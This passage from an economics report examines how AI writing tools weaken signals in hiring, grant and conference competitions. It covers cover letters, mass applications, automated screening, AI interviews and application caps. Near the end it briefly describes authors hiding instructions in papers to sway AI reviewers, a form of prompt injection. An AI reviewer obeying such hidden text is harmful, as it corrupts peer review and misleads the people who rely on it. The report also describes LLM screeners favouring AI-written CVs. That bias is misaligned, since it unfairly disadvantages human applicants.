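| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% | Simulated |
| Hiring of the least able fifth of workers | +14% | Simulated |
| Workers' surplus | −4% | Simulated |
| Employers' surplus | Up by less than 1% | Simulated |
| Total surplus | −1% | Simulated |

The real and simulated prices fell by similar amounts, but this only weakly supports the model. Each job also drew more than twice as many applications after ChatGPT's release, which could lower prices by itself.

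In the simulation, hiring fell most, by 24%, among able workers with high costs, who had relied on their letters to justify a higher price. Employers also hired newcomers about 7% less often and workers with a strong reputation about 2% more often.

Given these changes in who gets hired, a 1% fall in total surplus looks surprisingly small. The figures below are invented, but they give the same pattern as the simulation for a single job:

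| | With letters | Without letters |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work to the employer | $208 | $203.50 |
| Hired worker's cost of doing it | $56 | $55 |
| All applicants' writing costs | $2 | $0 |
| Total surplus | $150 | $148.50 |

Worse selection lowers the value of the work by $4.50, but applicants save $2 on writing, and the less able worker's cost of doing the job is $1 lower, so total surplus falls by $1.50. The price is a transfer, so it doesn't affect the total. If the price falls from $108 to $103, the employer's surplus rises from $100 to $100.50, although the work is worse. The workers' combined surplus falls from $50 to $48, even though they no longer have to write letters.

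### Less effort and worse selection

In the simulation, effort spent on cover letters falls to zero, which runs counter to the idea that AI increases effort in contests. The market still does slightly worse, because the letters had helped employers choose, so a measure of effort alone would show an improvement. Signalling theory predicts the same result when a signal stops working.

But the simulation assumes that writing takes no effort and that the number of applicants stays the same, so it can't show how total effort changed in practice. Total effort seems to have risen in Galdin and Silbert's data. Before ChatGPT, a job received about 29 applications at 1.47 minutes each, or about 43 minutes of applicants' time. From late March 2024, it received about 80 at 1.08 minutes each, or about 86 minutes. (Many applications have no usable time measurement. Counting those as zero lowers both totals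 but makes the proportional increase larger.) Some of the growth in applications may have nothing to do with AI. Even so, applicants as a group probably spent more time on each job, while employers learned less from their letters.

### The first months of the writing tool

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) examined the launch of the platform's tool more closely, using data on 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured how well a letter matched a job description by comparing their words, giving more weight to unusual ones.

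Access to the tool depended on a worker's membership plan, so the study could compare 3,853 workers who gained access with 14,395 who didn't, before and after the launch. Access increased the tailoring of cover letters by 0.16 standard deviations. Many workers with access rarely or never used the tool, and the estimated effect of using it was much larger, at 1.31 standard deviations. Workers whose letters were the least tailored before the launch improved the most.

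Access also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by about 5%. Cui and colleagues call this result suggestive because it doesn't hold up in their checks on whether the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The groups were different to begin with, as workers with access sent about 19 applications per active week, compared with 2 for the others. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the launch, and some workers may have started using that instead.

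The change in how employers read letters is clearer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest, so applicants who didn't use the tool lost some of the benefit too, though some of them may have used ChatGPT. Employers who had hired in the previous three months discounted tailored letters more than those who hadn't. Employers also gave more weight to reputation, whose link with callbacks grew by 22%.

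Both studies found that letters became less informative, although they measured letters differently. They differ more on the consequences. Cui and colleagues found no visible change in prices or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. One possible reason is that workers wrote only about 17% of letters with the tool in those months, while every letter is useless in the simulation. Cui and colleagues also suggest that employers made up for the loss by relying more on work histories. Galdin and Silbert's estimates give less reason to expect this to work, since reputation reveals so little about the ability they measure.

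Stable hiring and completion rates don't show that employers kept hiring equally able workers. The hiring rate includes every hire, whatever the worker's ability, and AI may have helped weaker programmers finish jobs that they would once have failed.

The letters may still be somewhat informative. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute, but spending about three extra minutes on editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Editing may help, or workers may edit more when a job suits them.

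### Better letters but no more interviews

*Labor market signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports two field experiments that tested AI-assisted letters for ordinary entry-level jobs. The *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted the paper in February 2026.

In one experiment, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and got a short lesson on prompting it. Two recruiters from each company graded the letters without knowing about the two groups.

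Letters in the ChatGPT group scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, though the evidence for this is statistically weak. As on Freelancer.com, the weakest letters gained most. Recruiters also rated how likely they would be to invite the applicant to an interview, and these ratings didn't rise significantly. But the experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the recruiters weren't arranging real interviews.

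The recruiters' grades suggest why better letters made so little difference. Introductions and closings improved, but recruiters cared most about clarity and about the section on the applicant's motivation. Students often asked ChatGPT for help with that section, without much success. Clarity didn't improve either, because although ChatGPT removed more than a third of the language errors, its longer words made the letters harder to read.

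On Freelancer.com, by contrast, employers had valued customisation, which the platform's tool could produce in seconds. If models newer than GPT-3.5 can convincingly explain why somebody wants a job, the most informative part of the Dutch letters could lose its value too.

In the other experiment, 401 recruiters each graded five of these letters. Those who had to guess which letters had involved ChatGPT were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Recruiters who knew which letters had involved it gave higher ratings to strong letters written without it and were more willing to interview their writers, but they did not mark down the AI-assisted letters. A strong writer could therefore gain by proving that they had not used AI, but saying so is not proof because anyone can make the same claim.

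Abbas Nejad and colleagues model how graduates and companies find each other and estimate that AI-assisted letters could make matching up to 0.8% less efficient. This is close to Galdin and Silbert's 1%, but the two models describe different markets, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

AI can make some applicants easier to judge. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) found in experiments on hiring and startup investing that giving applicants ChatGPT made employers and investors 4–9% less accurate overall. However, they became more accurate at judging applicants from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because weak English had been hiding good candidates. Many Freelancer.com workers live in countries where English is not the main language, but employers on the site had paid little attention to general writing quality, so this benefit may have been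 small.

### How far a freelance market resembles ordinary hiring

In both settings, employers read applications from strangers and talk to a few of them. But a Freelancer.com job typically takes hours or days, and the average letter before ChatGPT was 89 words long, compared with about 430 for the Dutch students. Freelancer.com also limits how many applications a worker can send each month. Cui and colleagues think this may be why they saw no large increase in applications after the launch, and warn that employers elsewhere could get far more.

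Employers on Freelancer.com can also see reviews of a worker's earlier jobs. People applying for a first job have no such record, so losing the information in cover letters could do more harm in their case. Longer interviews and tests could replace some of that information, but neither of the Freelancer.com studies includes their cost.

In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers end up slightly better off because workers without useful letters have to compete by asking for less pay. A company that advertises a job at a fixed salary gets no such discount, so nothing would offset the harm from a worse hire, which could last for years.

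## Mass applications and automated screening in hiring

AI tools can now find vacancies, write cover letters, fill in forms and submit applications. Employers therefore have more applications to read, while cover letters have become less useful for telling applicants apart.

Daniel Chait, who runs the recruiting-software company Greenhouse, calls the cycle of mass applications and automated screening an "AI doom loop". In his account, reported in Royle (2026), *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad*, a job seeker can pay about $20 for a tool that applies to every job on Greenhouse's platform. Recruiters then receive hundreds or thousands of applications in a day or two and use AI to filter them. Candidates who hear nothing back apply to even more jobs. Greenhouse sells products meant to fix this, so the phrase is partly marketing, but the loop follows from the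 ordinary logic of a contest.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 vacancies and each applies to 10 of them, so each vacancy gets 100 applications. If every application is equally likely to succeed, each has a 1% chance, and each person can expect 0.1 job offers. One person who buys a tool and sends 50 applications can expect about 0.5 offers. But once everyone sends 50, each application has a 0.2% chance, and each person can again expect 0.1 offers. Anyone who still sends 10 can expect 0.02.

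Employers now receive 50,000 applications instead of 10,000. At three minutes each, reading them takes 2,500 hours instead of 500, for the same 100 hires. Applicants may save time, since ten applications at 20 minutes each take over three hours, while 50 at one minute each take less than an hour.

Employers who automate the reading of applications save time but turn away more good candidates. Suppose 10 suitable candidates always apply for each vacancy, so any extra applications come from unsuitable people. A filter passes 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of the rest. The employer has time for 17 interviews and chooses at random if more than 17 people pass.

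| Applications | Pass the filter (suitable, unsuitable) | Suitable people interviewed | Suitable people turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8, 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 500 | 8, 49 | 2.4 on average | 7.6 on average |

The filter is as accurate as before, but mistaken rejections nearly quadruple. The employer may not notice, because it still interviews at least one suitable person about 95% of the time. Most of the harm falls on the candidates it turned away, who have good reason to send more applications next time.

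### How much applications have grown

LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, said in 2026 that job seekers were sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). Applications per vacancy can grow much faster than that, because they also depend on how many people are looking. If each person sends 30% more applications and there are 40% more job seekers per vacancy, applications per vacancy rise by 82%.

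Most figures for applications per vacancy come from recruiting-software companies, and each company's figures cover only its own customers. Greenhouse's figures appear in Royle's article and in *Congestion and signaling in the job market* (2025), a post on the economist Alvin Roth's blog that quotes Business Insider. HR Dive (2026), Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026) and BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals* give figures from three other companies.

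| Company | What it counts | Figures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | Average applications per vacancy | 242 in 2025, nearly three times the 2017 figure; 254 in mid-2026 | *Congestion and signaling in the job market*; Royle |
| Employ | Average applications per vacancy | 207 in 2024, 258 in 2025 | HR Dive |
| Workday | Median applicants per filled vacancy | 58 in 2025, 69 in 2026 | Past the Bots |
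| iCIMS | Average applicants per vacancy | 31 in April 2026 | BioSpectrum Jobs |

Only some employers face a flood of applications, and a few of them push the averages up. In *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (2026), Chait says that well-known companies can get tens of thousands of applications for one job, while similar but less famous ones may get very few. Joveo, another recruiting-technology vendor, reports up to nine times as many applicants per job as in November 2022, but also a continuing shortage of applicants for licensed jobs tied to one place. iCIMS found that applications fell by 10% between March 2025 and April 2026 while vacancies rose by 15%.

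The rise in applications doesn't seem to have slowed hiring much. Employ's customers took 63.5 days to fill a vacancy in 2025, slightly less than in 2024. Either employers have become faster at reading applications, or they look at many of them less closely.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

A weak labour market could explain much of the growth in applications, because people who can't find work keep applying, with or without AI. Burleigh reports that US vacancies fell to 7.08 million in August 2026 and that monthly hiring, excluding the pandemic, was near a ten-year low. BambooHR's *More Applicants, Fewer Hires* (2026), based on data from its own personnel software, found that completed hires had fallen every year since 2022 while applicant numbers had surged since 2021.

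But a weak market probably can't explain all of it. US unemployment in 2025 was about the same as in 2017, when Greenhouse's customers received about a third as many applications per vacancy. Unemployment is an imperfect guide, though, since it leaves out people who apply while they have a job. HireVue, which sells interviewing software, reports in its *Global Early Careers Benchmark 2026* that applications for graduate jobs in Australia rose 23% in a year while employers' demand for graduates stayed stable. Data from the employment platform Simplify, which Burleigh also cites, show average applications per user rising from 22 a month in 2024 to 45 in May 2025, though the platform's users may have changed too.

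Even the part that comes from technology isn't all due to AI, because one-click application buttons are older than ChatGPT. Workday found that 84% of job seekers used AI in their search, but many of them may only have polished a CV. One experiment suggests that better writing doesn't by itself lead people to apply more. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) randomly gave job seekers software help with their CVs. Those who got help got more jobs but sent no more applications over the next four weeks. They didn't know they were in an experiment, though, so they may not have realised that their chances had improved.

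No public data show how much of the volume of job applications is due to AI. AI and one-click application tools are most likely to matter for office and remote jobs at well-known employers, where applying is easy and many people want the job.

### Real candidates rejected as fakes

Some recruiters now reject applications that look machine-written or seem to come from an invented person. *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports a Greenhouse poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, in which 90% believed their company had turned away real candidates for this reason and 34% said they often did so. Greenhouse sells AI interviews, which it presents as the solution.

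The 90% is a share of respondents, not candidates, so a company that has made this mistake once counts the same as one that makes it every day. Most employers also never find out whether someone they rejected was real. The worry is still reasonable. Recruiters in the Dutch experiment did no better than chance when guessing which letters involved ChatGPT, so rejecting people on a suspicion of AI use could be close to rejecting them at random.

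### Screeners that prefer AI-written text

Applicants who write with AI may have an advantage when an AI system does the screening. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 CVs written by people before language models were widely used. They removed each CV's opening summary and had a language model write a new one from the rest. The same model then compared its summary with the original and picked the stronger one, without seeing the rest of the CV or any job description.

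After adjusting for length, style and overlap with the rest of the CV, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models chose their own summaries more often than human ones, by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, choosing its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. The three models checked against human judges tended to choose their own summary even when the judges thought the original was better.

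Models preferred their own summaries over another model's much less than over a human's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12%, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when human judgements were used to measure quality. Most of the effect could therefore be a general preference for AI-written text. The study can't confirm this, because no model chose between a human summary and one by a different model. If so, applicants gain mainly by using any capable model, and only a little by guessing which one the employer uses.

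Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five human-written CVs and five with summaries written by the screening model competed for four interviews, so an unbiased screener would pick two of each on average. Applicants with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. They took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places if those figures are relative increases, or 2.6 to 3.5 if they are percentage-point gaps, which is how the paper uses "more likely" elsewhere.

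Each applicant then has a reason to use the model, but if all ten do, there are still only four interviews. Using it takes applicants little time or money, so the main loss is likely to be worse selection, because a good candidate who writes without AI can miss the shortlist. The study didn't observe how applicants choose tools, and all its models date from 2024 or earlier.

Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary cut its preference from 82% to 61%. Letting two small models vote alongside it cut the preference to 30%, but replacing both small models with coin flips would have achieved most of that reduction, cutting it to 41%. Xu and colleagues measured how far the bias fell, but not whether the three models together chose better candidates.

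Employers might do better to rely less on what applicants write. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model an employer that can see applicants' qualifications and work history but has to infer everything else from reports that applicants can polish. Some applicants are much better at polishing than others, and the employer can't tell which ones. As these differences grow, the rule that is best for employer and applicants together approaches using the visible record alone. A two-track system recovers most of what the reports can still add. It admits people with strong records directly and gives some of the others a chance to qualify through a report. Without the second track, people looking for a first job would be at a disadvantage.

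### AI interviews

Automation can also give employers better information than the application did. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this, covering about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters then made every hiring decision.

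Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, reports that job starts and the number of people who stayed at least a month both rose by 18%. The people hired were no less productive, which suggests that recruiters didn't make more offers just by becoming less strict. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did well because its interviews were more consistent but still adapted to each applicant, which brought out more relevant information.

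The AI interviewer didn't clearly save recruiters work. About 7% of its interviews had technical problems, and recruiters took about twice as long to review its interview notes as they did to review notes from human interviewers, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. In another group, applicants could choose their interviewer, and nearly four in five chose the AI.

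*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested AI interviews for junior technical jobs. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the results. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. Of those chosen with the AI report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen from CVs and an automated CV score. In a second experiment, with 34,493 applications for one advertised job, the gap was 20 percentage points. The samples of finalists were small, so the first result is only just statistically significant and the second is not. Two of the four researchers work for micro1, which sells the interviewing system. The study didn't measure how well people did in the job.

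The AI interviews caught many exaggerated CVs. In the second experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed an interview had listed a required skill, such as JavaScript, in which the AI found no proficiency. A human expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's skill judgements.

The improvement takes up applicants' time. Each interview took 30 to 40 minutes, so the 1,108 interviews in the first experiment took applicants about 550 to 740 hours in total, for four advertised positions. An employer that pays almost nothing for another interview has little reason to limit them. About three-quarters of the people invited never completed their interview. Chait regards this kind of demand on applicants' time as an advantage, because nobody will apply to thousands of jobs if each one requires an interview.

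Whether it is good that some applicants drop out depends on who they are. Aka and colleagues found that completing the interview had more to do with motivation to find a job than with ability. But *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result from an experiment with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, requiring a recorded interview assessed by AI cut the number who continued by about 53%, with the largest drops among women and the most qualified applicants. Strong candidates may have other offers and see no point in an extra test.

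### Limits on applications

A cap on applications to each job is one of the best-tested remedies. In *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, Horton and Vasserman randomly applied a soft cap to about half of 46,000 job posts on a large online labour market. The platform hid a capped post from new applicants after 50 active applications or five days, whichever came first. Employers could reopen the post with a button, but only about 7% did.

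In *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024) found that a cap on applications per job cut applications by 11% and had no detectable effect on the chance of a hire or the quality of the match. Wages, hours and feedback hardly changed either. Only about 10% of jobs would normally get more than 50 applications, but those jobs accounted for about 40% of all applications. An applicant to a capped job was about 17% more likely to get it. So for these employers, the extra applications had mostly displaced other applicants without improving the hire.

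The cap might work less well against automated applicants. When 60 proposals can arrive within minutes, as they do on Freelancer.com, accepting the first 50 rewards whoever has the fastest software. A random draw from everyone who applied on the first day would avoid that race, but it wouldn't discourage people from applying.

LinkedIn has tested daily limits on its Easy Apply button but has apparently not published the results. *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search* (Fradkin, Bhole and Horton, 2026) reports experiments on a large job platform in which showing people how many others had applied for a vacancy steered them towards less crowded vacancies but also raised the total number of applications.

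### Charging for applications

Application fees cost the most for people who apply to many jobs. At $1 each, 20 applications cost $20, while 1,000 sent by software cost $1,000. The freelance platform Upwork sells tokens that workers spend on proposals, but evidence on how much this reduces the number of proposals is hard to find.

US medical graduates pay to apply for residencies, the hospital training posts they need before they can practise independently. The Sheriff of Sodium's *ERAS 2024 Preliminary Data Drop* (2023), on a doctor's blog, puts the price at about $10 each for the first 10 applications, rising to $27 each beyond 30. Yet the application service's revenue grew from $36 million to $120 million between 2008 and 2022. Medical careers are worth so much that fees of this size don't discourage many applications, and the organisation that collects the fees earns less when people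 submit fewer applications. Fees high enough to cut applications sharply would also exclude applicants who couldn't afford them.

### Scarce signals of interest

A platform can instead let applicants mark a few jobs as the ones they most want. Even with AI, an applicant who uses this signal on one job gives up using it on another. The American Economic Association has let new PhD economists send two such signals since 2006. Greenhouse's version, Dream Job, allows one a month, and Chait says applicants who use it get hired at about five times the usual rate. But people are likely to save the signal for jobs that suit them, so the signal itself may account for only part of the difference.

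US residencies provide more evidence, because nearly every specialty now uses signals and they differ in how many they allow. *How Changing Signaling Volume Impacts the Importance of Away Rotations* gives survey data for otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery):

| Year | Signals allowed | Average applications per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 70 |
| 2021 | 5 | 74 |
| 2022 | 4 | 75 |
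| 2023 | 7 | 79 |
| 2024 | 25 | 47 |

Applicants still applied widely when they had four to seven signals, but they applied to far fewer programmes when they had 25, presumably because an application without a signal had become nearly worthless. By 2024, 95.5% of successful applicants had signalled the programme that accepted them, according to *Analyzing Otolaryngology Signaling Match Trends Between 2018‐2024 With Other Surgical Specialties*. So a large allowance of signals works much like a cap on applications. Only 28% of applicants answered the survey behind the table, and there was no control group.

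Results in other specialties are mixed. In diagnostic radiology, applications per applicant fell 20% from their 2023 peak as the number of signals grew, according to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. The figure reportedly also fell in family medicine, which uses only five signals. But in pathology, which also uses signals, it rose slightly, from 51.6 in 2023 to 52.6 in 2025, according to the *ERAS 2025 End of Season Update* (2025) from the AAMC, the association of medical colleges that runs the application service.

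Signals save application reviewers less work than hoped. In *Inaugural year of preference signaling in IM subspecialty fellowships*, a survey of medical fellowship programmes, directors found signals useful for choosing whom to interview but didn't think they reduced the reading. The paper also cites a finding that a quarter of blood and cancer programmes read only applications with a signal. This saves time, but an applicant who misjudges where to send signals may not be considered at all.

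### Work tests, references and identity checks

Work tests measure skill more directly than cover letters do, as the AI interviews with a coding task showed. A test that applicants take at home loses this advantage if an AI model can do it for them. Supervised tests are harder to cheat on but cost more, so employers will probably give them only to shortlisted applicants. Employers would still need another way to choose the shortlist.

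References can be a stronger signal, because a former employer must be willing to vouch for the applicant. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment by Judd Kessler and Sara Heller that gave randomly chosen young workers a short letter of recommendation from their summer-job supervisor. The letter raised employment by 4.5% over the following year and earnings by 4.9% over four years. The study doesn't show how much of these gains came from displacing applicants without letters.

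Identity checks could stop one person from applying under several names and protect real applicants from being rejected as suspected fakes. They can't show whether someone can do the job, and a verified person can still send a thousand applications. There seem to be no published measurements of how these checks affect application numbers or the quality of hires.

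## Research grants and conference papers

Researchers compete for a funder's fixed budget by writing proposals, and most of them get nothing for the work. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* describes a "Scientist's Dilemma" in which each scientist does best by submitting as many proposals as possible, but if everyone submitted fewer, their chances might stay the same and they would have more time for research. At the US National Science Foundation, the number of proposals rose by 40% after 2001, and the success rate fell from 27% in 2002 to 20–22% in 2004–2008.

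### When proposals cost as much as the research

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, cite a survey in which faculty at top US universities spent 19% of their research time preparing proposals. They ask how much of a funding programme's benefit this effort cancels out.

In one model of grant competitions, researchers have project ideas of different value. The funder can't see the value of an idea, so it funds the strongest proposals. A strong proposal takes less effort to write about a good idea than a poor one, so the strength of a proposal signals the value of the idea. Writing proposals takes time away from science, but it also sharpens ideas. In the main example, researchers recover a third of their effort that way, and the rest is wasted.

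Suppose reviewers judge proposals perfectly, the best idea is worth 100, and the funder can support 15% of researchers. In Gross and Bergstrom's example, the weakest winning idea is then worth 71. Researchers with slightly weaker ideas also want grants, so the standard for a winning proposal rises until meeting it would take them 71 in wasted effort, which leaves them no reason to apply. All the winners meet the same standard, but those with better ideas waste less effort meeting it. Someone with an idea worth 90 wastes 71 × 71/90, or 56, for a net gain of 34.

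Their formulas give these averages for each grant:

| Share of researchers funded | Value of the research | Waste | Net gain | Net gain if winning also brings prestige worth 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 66 | 38 | 28 | 9 |
| 15% | 81 | 63 | 18 | −4 |
| 1% | 95 | 90 | 5 | −19 |

As grants become scarcer, the weakest winning idea gets closer in value to the best one, so even the best researcher has to put in effort worth nearly as much as the prize. The last column adds a private reward, such as promotion. The reward makes everyone work harder on proposals without changing who wins, and science can end up worse off than if the funder had chosen researchers at random.

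Gross and Bergstrom chose these parameters as illustrations, not estimates. But with perfect judging, the net gain always shrinks towards zero as the number of grants falls to one. Imperfect judging helps because top researchers have less reason to keep polishing their proposals if reviewers can't tell the excellent ones apart.

The model doesn't include AI, but if AI reduced the work needed for every proposal by the same percentage, the waste would stay the same, as in Frankel and Kartik's signalling model. If AI also made it as easy to write a strong proposal for a poor idea as for a good one, every winner in the 15% case would waste 71, and the average net gain would fall from 18 to about 10.

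Two attempts to reduce paperwork fit this prediction. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its main application form, but researchers then spent more time on their proposals. The National Science Foundation tried a two-stage application process in two of its biology divisions in 2012, but dropped it after finding that it hardly reduced the total workload.

### Partial lotteries

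In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough and the funder draws the winners from those at random. Suppose 45% of researchers qualify and a third of those get a grant, so the funder still supports 15%. Qualifying is worth a third of a grant, so each researcher spends a third as much as they would if qualifying guaranteed one. Three people qualify for every grant, so the waste per grant is 38, the same as in the table's first row. The average funded project is worth 66 instead of 81, but the net gain rises from 18 to 28.

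The model leaves out reviewers' time and assumes that a lottery would attract the same people with the same ideas. Gross and Bergstrom knew of no data comparing the efficiency of lotteries and ordinary competitions, although two funding programmes in New Zealand and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany had begun using partial lotteries. A later study of a German funding line, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, also links a lottery to lower estimated costs. In that programme the draw came before the review, so it could save reviewers' time too. An association in one programme is limited evidence, but it is consistent with the model's prediction.

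### The NIH limit

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) limits applications instead. NIH (2025) says that AI tools let some principal investigators, the researchers who lead projects, submit more than 40 applications in one round. Since the September 25, 2025 deadline, it has accepted no more than six a year from each investigator. Renewals, resubmissions and applications with several lead investigators count towards the limit, but training grants and conference grants are exempt. NIH also refuses to treat an application "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own idea. If it detects such use after making an award, it can suspend or end the grant.

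The limit remains in effect, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, a university notice to researchers. NIH expected it to affect relatively few investigators, so it was unlikely to cut total applications by much, but it does stop one person from taking up a large share of reviewers' time. An investigator with 40 drafts now has to choose the best six, though they may spend some of the time saved polishing those six.

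By August 2026 NIH had also proposed to cap the number of research grants one person can hold at once. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) discusses the proposal. Researchers at the cap would have no reason to apply for more grants.

### A flood of papers

Conference papers also compete for limited places, and submissions have grown quickly. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had 30,709 submissions in 2026, up from 21,575 in 2025 and 9,122 in 2021, according to figures collected in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, a blog post by Raffel, puts the 2026 figure at around 40,000, perhaps because it counts papers at an earlier stage. ICLR, another large conference, had 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. It received about 60,000 for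 2027, according to a social media post by Hiemstra (2026), though that count may include papers that ICLR will later remove.

According to ICLR, much of the field's growth came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research, but those tools have made it far easier to produce something that looks like a paper.

The number of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. ACL Rolling Review is the shared review system of several language-technology conferences. Its *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions rose by 62% between January and May 2026, from 10,518 to 17,087, while the number of qualified reviewers rose by 23%. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that NeurIPS needed 184,000 hours of expert time in 2026, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. About three-quarters of that time went to papers that NeurIPS rejected.

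All this work produces rather unreliable decisions. NeurIPS twice gave a sample of papers to two separate committees, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Two committees choosing at random would have agreed on about a quarter of the accepted papers. In a simulation that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to these experiments, a paper from the bottom half has a 5% chance of acceptance. An author who submitted 20 such papers could therefore expect one acceptance, and the submissions would take up 120 hours of other people's time. Unreliable judging may discourage polishing, as in the grant model, but it also gives authors a reason to submit more papers.

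Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, considers how readers respond when papers become easier to write but not to check. Suppose readers gain 1 from using a correct result, lose 2 from using a wrong one, and spend effort worth 0.2 to check a paper. They should then ignore authors who are right less than 20% of the time, trust those who are right at least 90% of the time, and check the rest. As more papers compete for readers' attention, checking effectively takes more effort. If that effort rises to 0.5, readers check only authors who are right between 50% and 75% of the time. They ignore unknown researchers and trust famous ones without checking. AI reverses this only if it reduces the effort of checking by a larger proportion than the effort of writing.

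An author's reputation already affects reviewers. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when they saw only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, and 65% did so when they saw only the name of its junior co-author. Hiding authors' names during review, as ICLR does, should reduce this effect.

### AI on both sides of the review

Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR 2026 paper and asked for help on social media, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The detection company Pangram then scanned the conference's papers and reviews. It classed 21% of the reviews and 1% of the papers as entirely AI-generated, and another 9% of the papers as more than half AI-generated, according to *Nature*'s report, summarised in daily.dev's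 *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*.

These figures depend on a detector, and ICLR (2026) calls the accuracy of such tools "far from perfect". The organisers ran two detectors and told the senior reviewers which reviews both had flagged, but let the senior reviewers decide what to make of them. Invented references were easier to prove. Software flagged suspicious ones, at least three people checked each flagged paper, and ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference. An author can generate a false reference in a second, so the people who check it do most of the work.

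AI reviewers save time but may favour the wrong papers. In another part of Kuhle's model, readers rely on the majority view of many papers, and independent papers are right 80% of the time. When a widely used AI is wrong, the majority is still right as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers copy that AI's answer. If an AI referee also rejects half the papers that disagree with it, this limit falls to about 17%, because some of the rejected papers would have corrected the mistake.

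Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers by hiding instructions in their papers, in text that a human reader wouldn't notice. This is pure rent-seeking, because the text can help a paper get accepted but adds nothing to the research. It also gives conferences another thing to check for.

### Limits on submissions

For 2027, the conference ICLR limits each author to 20 papers. Only one of these can be a paper with no author who qualifies as a reviewer. To qualify, an author needs an earlier paper at a major venue. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. It rejects excess papers at random, so authors can't submit too many and count on keeping their favourites.

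Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this new-author rule and two stricter ones:

| Limit | Reviewing hours saved | Share of the best 3% of papers accepted | Share of blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91% | – |
| ICLR's new-author rule | 4% | 89% | 76% |
| At least one author with a past acceptance | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24% | 89% | 29% |

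The first two rules heavily burden the newest authors, who make up 29% of the simulated researchers, because they have no past acceptance of their own and have to rely on a co-author's. These rules also don't improve selection, because decisions are so noisy that a past acceptance is weak evidence of ability. ICLR's 20-paper cap saves even less, since fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded 20 papers in 2026. Its organisers set the cap high because junior researchers can't always control how many papers a senior colleague joins. They also admit that the new-author rule could tempt qualified reviewers to sell or trade "gift authorships" on papers they didn't work on.

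arXiv, where researchers post papers before review, received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026 despite a new cap on authors, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the cap.

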